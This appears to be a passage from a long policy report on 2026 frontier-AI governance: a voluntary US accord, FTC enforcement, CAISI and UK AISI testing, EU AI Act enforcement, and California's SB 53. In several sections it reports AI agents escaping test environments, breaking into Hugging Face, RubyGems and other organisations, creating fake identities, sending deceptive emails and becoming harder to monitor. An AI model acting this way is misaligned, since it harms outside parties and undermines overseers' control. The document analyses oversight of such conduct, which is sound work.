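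A CFIUS agreement must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord does poorly on this test, and worse on some requirements than on others.

The accord's effectiveness is the hardest to judge. Auditors may catch problems that a company's staff have missed or would rather ignore, and the board committee lets them bypass executives who are eager to launch. But the National Law Review points out that the accord does not specify what the committee must do about a serious problem. Directors could respond to an alarming audit by asking for a plan to fix the problem and letting the release go ahead in the meantime. The former reviewer adds that the companies' commercial incentives are unchanged.

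Outsiders could verify that a board committee exists and, if the company names its auditor, who the auditor is. They could verify much less about the audit itself, because the signatories set no standards for auditors' qualifications, independence or methods and did not promise to publish the findings. A company can also pick and pay its own auditor. No government body is responsible for monitoring compliance, and the accord sets no penalty for noncompliance.

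The comparison with CFIUS is somewhat unfair because the president can block a foreign investment that endangers national security, which gives the committee leverage in negotiations. No statute gives him the same general power over AI models. Lutnick's letter is worded as loosely as the accord, but it would do better on monitoring and enforcement because the Commerce Department had a power it could fall back on.

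The accord may matter more as a draft of a law. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The National Law Review suggests that Congress could require internal controls and independent assessments, and leave auditor standards to regulators. Companies that had publicly called these measures critical would find it awkward to lobby against them.

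### Broken promises and the Federal Trade Commission

A pledge with no penalty can still gain some legal force through consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against signatories that break their public promises. Londono (2026) relays this point in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

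Mondaq's *Those AI Commitments From The Tech Companies Aren't* explained this mechanism before the accord, in July 2023, when seven companies made an earlier set of pledges to the Biden White House. The FTC can challenge false or misleading statements to consumers, including a false claim to follow voluntary principles. It has brought many cases against companies that claimed to comply with Safe Harbor or Privacy Shield, two programmes for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. The commission considers what a company implies as well as what it states, and the overall impression a reasonable consumer would get. The words "believe" and "should" may therefore give a company less protection from the FTC than they would in a contract dispute.

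If a signatory told customers it follows the accord but never hired an auditor, the FTC would have a fairly strong case. If the company instead hired a friendly auditor for a week of light work, the FTC would have to argue about the meaning of "independent", which the accord does not define. The data transfer cases were often easier because officials could look up whether a company had a current certification.

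The immediate penalty might also be small. In an ordinary deception case, the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first offence. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek fines if the company violates it. A promise could therefore become legally binding, but only after the company has broken it. Companies can also reduce their legal risk by rarely mentioning the accord to customers, which makes their promises harder for everyone else to check.

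FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The investigation may give the commission documents and testimony that would expose a broken promise, but Baker Botts links it to a series of break-ins by AI agents, not to the accord. Ferguson is also vice chair of a White House task force on AI, so a case against a signatory would depend on an official who works closely with the administration that negotiated the accord. State authorities have almost the same powers over deceptive claims, according to Mondaq, so a state attorney general could bring a case that the FTC declined.

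### Testing agreements with CAISI

Testing agreements have produced more evidence of what companies do. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that these and earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI cover five developers. When it announced them, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models still unreleased. Developers often gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers could measure what a model could do and not only how well it refused requests.

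Those evaluations are better evidence than the wording of any agreement, because a developer that only wanted to look cooperative would have little reason to hand over a model without safeguards. But they don't show how consistently developers cooperate. CAISI did not report how many models were released untested, or whether any developer delayed a release until the results were ready. It described the agreements as supporting "voluntary product improvements", so testers who find a flaw apparently can't insist that the developer fix it.

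The government can be unreliable in such a bargain too. In May, CAISI described itself as the industry's designated primary government contact for testing, but the June 2 order passed it over less than a month later.

### The unpublished August agreement

The companies accepted further testing at a White House meeting on August 4. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those present agreed to the voluntary review framework that the June order had called for. The terms are known only from reports and anonymous sources.

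On these accounts, the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers are to submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch. During a review of up to 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment and the developer's own employees have only limited access.

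If the detail about employees is right, companies have agreed to restrict their own use of an unreleased model, although the June 2 order contains no such request. Published rules are weak on internal use, so the secret promise may be stricter than the law on this point. It is more lenient in another respect, because it appears to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework. ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) is an AI policy nonprofit. The signatories ranged from the progressive group Public Citizen to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that officials might withhold some parts for security reasons, but wanted to see the standards, requirements and structure. They also warned that sharing the framework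 only with the largest companies could entrench those companies' models.

Secrecy can also make the promise less binding. If a developer released a covered model without submitting it, only officials and the companies that had seen the terms could recognise a breach. Officials could ignore it, and the public would have no basis for objecting.

### The request about British testers

In September 2026, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them.

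There is fairly good evidence that the request was made. Politico reported it first, and both Stan and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, rely on that report, so their articles do not independently confirm it. But a British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and a senior American official defended it to Politico on the grounds that the companies were American. The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

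The request was for a delay, so Kelly overstates this by writing that the institute "won't be granted access". A delay can still use up most of the testing time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before its planned release. If the American review takes 30 days, British testers have ten days left. If it takes 40, they get the model when the public does, and any flaw they find is already in the released product.

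Earlier tests suggest what kind of behaviour such a delay could leave undetected before a launch. Nolan reports that in July, while testing Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, UK AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important safeguards, so ordinary users might not have seen the same behaviour. Developers would presumably still want to know about it before a launch, but by July both models had already reached some customers.

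The American official told Politico that reviewing models first had been the policy for "every new frontier model". The July tests are consistent with this, because US officials had already dealt with both models in June.

Anthropic appears to have complied with the request. It did not give Mythos 5.1 to the institute, and Stan found no public explanation from the company. On paper, its cooperation with both governments was voluntary. When the two arrangements conflicted, it apparently deferred to the government that had taken its models offline three months earlier. Britain has skilled testers but no comparable power over an American developer. The institute therefore lost early access to a frontier model even though no published British rule had changed.

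### Scoring the 2023 pledges

It is too early to know whether the companies will keep the September accord. The 2023 pledges to the Biden White House have a longer record. Seven companies signed them that July, and later signatories brought the total to 16. In 2025, researchers scored all 16 on how well they had kept their eight commitments. They turned each commitment into specific criteria and gave credit only for what a company had publicly disclosed.

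The companies averaged a little over half of the available points. The top six were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier also tended to score higher.

Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

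A zero does not show that a company left its weights unprotected. Let *c* be the share of the criteria that a company meets, and *d* the share of those for which it has published evidence. If it gets no credit for criteria it has failed to meet:

- score = *c* × *d*

A company that scores 17% may meet only 17% of the criteria and publish evidence for all of those, or meet 85% and publish evidence for a fifth of those. If its statements are true, it meets at least 17%. A company that scores zero could meet none of the criteria, all of them, or any number in between.

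Silence about security can be reasonable, because a detailed description of defences would help attackers. Some zeros may also reflect a company's business. Meta and Stability AI have released the weights of many of their models for anyone to download, so they have fewer secrets to protect, though the pledge still applies to weights they haven't released. But the need for secrecy doesn't excuse every omission, because a company could report that an outside firm had tested its security without revealing how the defences work.

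Researchers also can't tell from the scores how much the pledges changed companies' behavior. Frontier Model Forum members are mostly large companies with staff who can write safety reports, and some were publishing such reports before July 2023. If a company scored 60% in 2025 but would have scored 50% on the same criteria in early 2023, the pledge could explain at most ten percentage points of its score, assuming disclosure would not otherwise have declined. To estimate the effect, researchers would need earlier scores for each company and for similar companies that never signed.

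The September accord has the same weakness as the 2023 pledges, since the companies did not promise to publish evidence that they had kept it. Someone scoring compliance could easily check whether the companies "meet regularly" but might learn almost nothing about the audits. A government body could inspect the evidence in confidence and publish only whether each company had passed. CAISI would have been the obvious candidate, but in June the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments.

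## The European Union: binding duties and how far they are enforced

In June 2026, American officials held back two companies' models, although the United States had hardly any published rules on releases. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, puts binding duties on frontier developers, and the European Commission can fine a company that breaches them or take its model off the market. By early December 2026, the duties had applied for sixteen months and the Commission had been able to enforce them for four. As far as the public knows, it had used only its mildest power, requesting information.

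### Duties, dates and the maximum fine

The Act has two layers of duties for "providers", the companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Under the first layer, all providers must document their models, give some of that information to companies that build on the models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty, according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*.

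The second layer covers models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), a threshold that frontier models generally exceed. Providers of models in this layer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack or theft. The risks include biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

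Both layers have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). dpa's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) reports that supervision of models released before 2 August 2025 starts only in August 2027. Frontier developers replace their models so often that this delay soon stops mattering to them. The postponement in the "Digital Omnibus" of July 2026 mainly concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and did not change these dates.

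The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. Exclusion from the European market could cost far more. If that developer made a quarter of its sales in the EU, it would lose €5 billion in revenue from a year's exclusion, more than eight times the maximum fine.

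### From a duty to a fine

The Commission's AI Office supervises these models. A case can pass through several steps before a company pays anything, and officials have a choice at nearly all of them.

| Step | What officials can decide | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | How to read unclear terms in the Act | Published in July 2025 |
| Code of Practice | Whether a company's measures live up to it | Talks with signatories, mostly private |
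| Information request | Whom to ask, what to ask and how long to allow | More than 30 requests |
| Evaluation | Whether to test a model, and what access to demand | No compulsory test announced |
| Corrective measure | Whether to seek a fix, a restriction or a recall | None announced |
| Fine | Whether to fine, and how much up to the maximum | None |
| Court review | Nothing, because judges decide | No fine to review |

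The Commission can also accept commitments from a provider and make them binding, which ends the case. On paper, these commitments are much stronger than the White House accord of September 2026, because breaking them can lead to a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A company in Europe therefore gets a formal decision that it can challenge, unlike OpenAI in June or a Chinese developer stuck in repeated rounds of testing.

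The Commission's power to evaluate models has changed most since August. In May, the Commission still depended on companies' goodwill. OpenAI had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed in June, after months of requests, The Next Web reports. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer quoted there, says a company that blocks an evaluation can now be fined even if it has done nothing else wrong.

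That may not be enough for the most sensitive models. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* links the delay in testing Mythos to US export controls and reports that an anonymous EU official admitted the problem could recur. If the US bars foreigners from using a model and the EU demands to test it, the developer has to disobey one of them. It would probably obey the US, because the Commission would need months to impose a fine, whereas the Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

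### The requests of August 2026 and what followed

On 26 August, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said officials had sent safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. The questions covered how the companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored a model after release. The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about it.

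Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv had reported them three days earlier.

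Whether a company must answer an information request may depend on whether the request is a "simple" one. Mondaq calls information requests legally binding, but also explains that, for other kinds of AI system, a company need not answer a simple request, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. According to Euractiv, model providers are legally obliged to answer, but they risk a fine for silence only after the Commission sends a further request, so a developer could apparently ignore the first one with little consequence.

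In July, agents running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Both companies had briefed the Commission on the incidents by 31 July, according to The Financial Express. They also voluntarily handed over documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office found these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, but Constantin could not independently verify the report.

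On 6 November the Commission asked both companies more specific follow-up questions. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that officials wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new frontier models are getting harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

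In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Headlines had been calling this an investigation since October, although the Commission had not opened formal proceedings.

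So far the AI Office has asked harder questions when the answers fell short. It has also been slow, and had opened no formal case more than four months after the Hugging Face attack. American officials had acted against Fable 5 within days, but before anyone had finished checking the evidence.

### What signing the Code of Practice changes

The Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not specify how. Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta refused to sign, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), which refers to xAI as X.

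In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said that it would focus on whether companies that signed the Code kept to it, and that these companies could expect more trust. Companies that refused to sign would have to show that they met the Act's duties in some other way, for example by comparing their own measures with the Code's. They might also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office would know less about them. Under the Act, the Commission must take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

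Signing the Code therefore replaces a vague duty with a detailed one and lowers the chance of regulatory trouble. The detail is still growing. Commitment 8 covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk, and in October 2026 the European Commission published a study of how to interpret it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The study applies the methods lawyers use to interpret statutes, such as looking at the ordinary meaning of the words and the purpose behind them, and ends with a checklist. Neither the checklist nor the Code is law, but a signatory that ignored both would be expected to explain why.

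Parts of the Code may be turning into requirements for providers that didn't sign it. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the AI Act obliges providers of very capable models to have outside experts test them. The Act's articles require evaluation and adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, but they don't require outsiders to do it. A recital mentions "internal or independent external testing". Under the Code, signatories commit to using independent external evaluators, with exceptions. Virkkunen may have been speaking loosely, but if her officials apply the same standard to Meta, it will have to meet this commitment even though it declined to make it.

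Mätzler similarly says the AI Office expects a provider to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". A company that refused to sign is legally required to comply with the Act, not with the chapters. In practice, refusing may have given it little extra freedom and added the work of proving that its own methods are as good.

It is harder to show that the Commission has treated signatories more gently. Virkkunen said that some providers didn't get the August safety questions because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. That is consistent with the promise of more trust, but she didn't name the recipients. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that have faced the most questions in public, both signed, so signing evidently doesn't spare a company much scrutiny after a serious incident.

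### Which incidents must a developer report?

Incident reporting is the best example of how much depends on interpretation. Providers of models with systemic risk must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident by its result, which can be any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
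- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The Code is more specific. It gives signatories five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

A break-in at a software company is hard to place on the Act's list. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that it had to. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, thinks it did have to, but warns that the duty may not cover future attacks. If an agent copied thousands of private files and nobody died, a court would have to decide whether the theft counted as serious harm to property.

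OpenAI's earlier incident at RubyGems, a site that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language, is a more borderline case. In May, some of OpenAI's systems got into the site. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches*. OpenAI said the systems had used the site only to reach the internet for harmless tasks. The disruption was real but reversible, and it is unclear whether a code-sharing site counts as critical infrastructure.

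A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems. This is good evidence that none arrived, but it doesn't settle whether the Act required one. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that it did, while Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

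A second difficulty could matter more. The Act excludes research, testing and development that takes place before a model goes on the market, and the summer's incidents happened during tests. "Testing in real world conditions" is not excluded, but that exception may not cover the incidents, even though an agent broke into another company. The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended the agents to escape.

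The Commission reads its powers broadly. It told Soares that providers' duties apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AFP that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onward if a provider loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Four members of the European Parliament disagree, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act. They say the current rules don't apply to research, testing or development.

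Benifei's opinion deserves some weight because he helped write the law, but he is also campaigning to add liability rules to it and so has a reason to stress its gaps. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar whom Soares interviewed, is more cautious. He calls the Act product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

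The Commission can reasonably answer that a duty to evaluate a dangerous model would achieve little if it began only after release, and one of the Act's recitals expects evaluations before a model first goes on the market. The exclusion also shouldn't help a company that was testing a model it had already released. The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested another route, treating an escape as a sign that the company assessed its risks badly. This would work best if the company later sold the model in Europe, since the poor assessment would then concern a product the Act clearly covers.

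No court has ruled on any of this. According to the guidelines, only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and neither a spokesman's statement nor OpenAI's decision to file a report would bind the judges. If they sided with Benifei, the Commission would have been receiving reports and documents that no one was obliged to provide. On this one point, practice in 2026 would have been stricter than the law, although people usually accuse the EU of applying its laws less strictly than they are written.

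The reporting duty also has a practical weakness that courts can't fix, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. Virkkunen said that the AI Office had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The chance of detection therefore depends largely on how well developers monitor their models.

### Why there have been no fines

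The absence of fines may mean that enforcement is weak, or that companies are complying after private talks with a regulator that has only just received its powers. Four months is too short to tell, because the regulator has to collect evidence, send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before it can impose a fine. Suppose that a determined regulator had a 2% chance of imposing a fine in that time and a weak regulator had no chance. Someone who thought the two equally likely in August should now put the probability of a weak regulator at 50.5% (1 ÷ 1.98). The figures are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar result.

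Formal proceedings will be more informative because they come sooner. If a determined regulator had a 10% chance of opening no proceedings within two years and a weak one had a 60% chance, two years without proceedings would raise the probability that the regulator is weak from 50% to about 86%.

Staffing is the strongest evidence for weak enforcement. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) counts 36 people in the unit that evaluates models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* estimates that about 35 of the AI Office's roughly 145 employees work on the most powerful models, and that the job probably needs more than 150. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit. Counts of the whole office vary, but these three counts of the staff working on frontier models are close.

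The Commission is hiring, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported 38 additional posts in July. If all of them went to frontier models and were not already counted in the 36, the team would have 74 people, about half of what it needs by Dagens PS's estimate. The shortage may be less severe than it sounds because there are few frontier developers. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, has urged the AI Office to concentrate on them. A few dozen capable people can question five or six companies fairly thoroughly, though they would struggle to repeat the companies' own tests.

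Pressure from Washington is another possible cause. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google in July under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, said it would pay "a very big price", and threatened tariffs. Commissioners have reason to expect the same reaction if they fine OpenAI. But the Google case shows that they will fine a large American company even when they expect the president to be furious. If pressure is holding back enforcement of the AI Act, it is probably making officials slower and more careful rather than stopping them altogether.

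Some evidence also supports the other reading. Mätzler writes that the AI Office's approach to providers before August was "very cooperative", and a Commission official told Soares that the Commission intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue". Regnier says the rules are working, citing information that companies have already had to give regulators, but he declined to provide details.

The copyright requests suggest that dialogue has not worked well. A year after the duty to publish a training summary took effect, more than 30 companies had not satisfied the Commission. Some of them may sell only older models, which have until August 2027 to comply, so the number of breaches could be lower. Even so, a year of duties without penalties seems to have had little effect on many companies. Frontier developers may have been more cooperative on safety, where they have more at stake, but the evidence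 is confidential.

The claim that dialogue works would be supported if a company changed its safety practices on a known date, after a question from the AI Office and before any other authority had asked for the change. Such evidence will be hard to find, because OpenAI and Anthropic already had urgent reasons to tighten security after the summer. The way officials respond to a bad answer would also be useful evidence. If they require an evaluation or a binding commitment, their earlier patience was probably a strategy, but if they send a third and fourth letter, it looks more like reluctance to enforce. Their treatment of Mistral would be a useful comparison because the company is French, so no American president will threaten tariffs over it.

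An outside observer could also compare the timing of the Commission's decisions with the calendar of trade talks, but this would not show why a decision was delayed. If the Commission postpones the planned proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic until January, the reason could be diplomatic, or its lawyers may need more time to prepare a case about the testing exclusion.

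## American state laws: duties whose content developers write

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it. Each developer therefore writes the detail of its own duties, whereas in Europe most of that detail comes from a shared Code of Practice. Two companies covered by SB 53 can have very different obligations, and an observer has to read their frameworks to know how strict the written rules are.

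### What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves open

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and comply with it
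- publish a report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators
- send California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses
- report critical safety incidents to OES within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger

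The framework must address ten subjects, including the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the safeguards that would follow and the use of outside assessors. But the developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each one. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards and has developers explain "whether and how" they manage these risks.

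The legislature did set the penalty, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. It also banned materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The law has no such exception for breaking the framework.

A developer can also weaken the promises in its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. Read literally, this would let a company drop a safeguard on March 1, release a model the next day and publish the change by March 31. A court might reject that reading, because the law also requires the company to publish the framework that applies to its models.

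### A testable clause and a vague one

Suppose that two developers adopt different clauses about hacking. Both clauses are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | "If a model completes more than 20% of our 200 attack tasks, an outside firm will test its safeguards for 15 days before release." | "We assess whether a model could significantly assist cyberattacks and apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." |
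| What the state must prove | The score and the number of days | That the risk was significant and the safeguards were inappropriate |
| Likely evidence | Test logs and the firm's invoices | Competing experts and internal messages |

Each company then builds a model that completes 52 of the 200 tasks, or 26%, and releases it after nine days of outside testing, so their conduct and the danger to the public are the same. Developer A has broken its framework because the testing was six days too short. Developer B has probably complied, since it assessed the risk and can argue that nine days were appropriate.

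To apply the earlier penalty model, suppose that the Attorney General has a 20% chance of noticing either release, and could prove a violation 90% of the time against A but only 5% of the time against B:

- A's expected penalty = 0.2 × 0.9 × $1 million = $180,000
- B's expected penalty = 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10,000

The precise promise exposes A to 18 times as much liability, but neither sum is likely to change a release date. At the $5 million a day assumed earlier, waiting the other six days would cost A $30 million. The state would have to count about 167 separate violations for the expected penalty to match that. SB 53 doesn't define what counts as one violation, but if each day the model stayed on the market counted, reaching 167 would take about five and a half months.

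The fine is therefore a weak reason to write vaguely. Fear of embarrassment is probably a stronger one, because anyone can report that a company broke a numerical promise. But a precise clause also helps the company that writes it, since staff know what they have to do and customers can see what they are getting.

### How companies have drafted their promises

Anthropic's conduct is the most relevant evidence. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* reports that the company had a detailed Responsible Scaling Policy but did not submit it to comply with SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines tiers of risk but, Gallagher says, attaches no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the older policy's central promise to pause development if it could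 not meet its safety thresholds.

Gallagher's description of the compliance framework comes from a critic, as she writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on these issues. Still, the sequence is what we would expect from the two invented clauses. Another, more favourable explanation is that companies would make fewer ambitious promises if every one became enforceable, so a separate legal document may have allowed Anthropic to keep a more demanding voluntary one.

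A court may not accept the separation. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, a definition that could also cover the voluntary policy. The false-statement rule could apply if Anthropic misled people about how it manages such risks, whichever document it had broken.

A developer can break a testable promise openly, as xAI did. In August 2025 the company promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, and said the threshold did not apply to a coding model. If SB 53 had already been in force, the Attorney General would have needed little more than the score and the wording of the promise to bring a case. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%, which could mean that the threshold had led xAI to improve the model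 or that the company had aimed just below it.

Google's wording falls between the two invented clauses. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Gallagher, Google first answered that its evaluations of the older model applied, then said it had done additional ones. "Material" is vague, but it would be hard to argue that an increase of that size doesn't qualify.

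### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53, against OpenAI, within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its safety report treated the model as "High" capability in cybersecurity under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, although OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level. The Midas Project claimed that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

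OpenAI denied breaking the law. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said that the safety report clarified it. OpenAI read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

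The critics have the stronger argument about the wording. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the text was clear, and Gallagher names two other outside commentators who agreed. By calling the wording ambiguous, OpenAI concedes that the critics' reading is reasonable. A company that can settle such an ambiguity in the document announcing the release has a great deal of control over its own legal duty.

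Autonomy is harder to judge. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on tests of related abilities. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Neither point shows whether GPT-5.3-Codex had the kind of autonomy OpenAI meant.

If a court adopted the critics' reading, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would protect it only from a claim that it had misled the public. The company would still have failed to comply with its framework, though a judge might set a lower fine. No court has ruled on this. When Nolan asked, the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that experts were again questioning whether the company had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment,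 this time for models it used internally at scale.

### The Carnegie report and the choices left to officials

How strict SB 53 will be depends only partly on what companies write. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, singles out three choices that California has to make: which companies the rules cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials sort information about incidents. It also calls for a stronger system for evaluating models and checking what companies claim.

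Their defence of the law starts from a dilemma. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check the claims. Lawmakers can then use the evidence to write better rules. On this view, a modest law can be worthwhile even if it prevents little harm itself. But vague frameworks are also more damaging on this view, because a company that promises only "appropriate" safeguards gives lawmakers little to learn from.

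The report discloses that several contributors took new positions after finishing their work on it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is now at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. Michael Chen has joined OES, which receives the incident reports, and two others now work at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. People hoping to work for a developer may be reluctant to antagonise it, but these moves don't show that anyone softened a conclusion. Some of the report's authors already favoured the approach. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) had called SB 53 a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures".

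#### Coverage

The revenue test can exempt a company with a very powerful model from having to write a framework. A start-up that had spent billions on training but had barely begun to sell anything would not need one, though it would still have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses. Officials may also struggle to identify covered companies because, as Kwon and Casper point out, California does not require them to register. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, and must consider how easily outsiders could verify which companies meet them.

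#### Incidents

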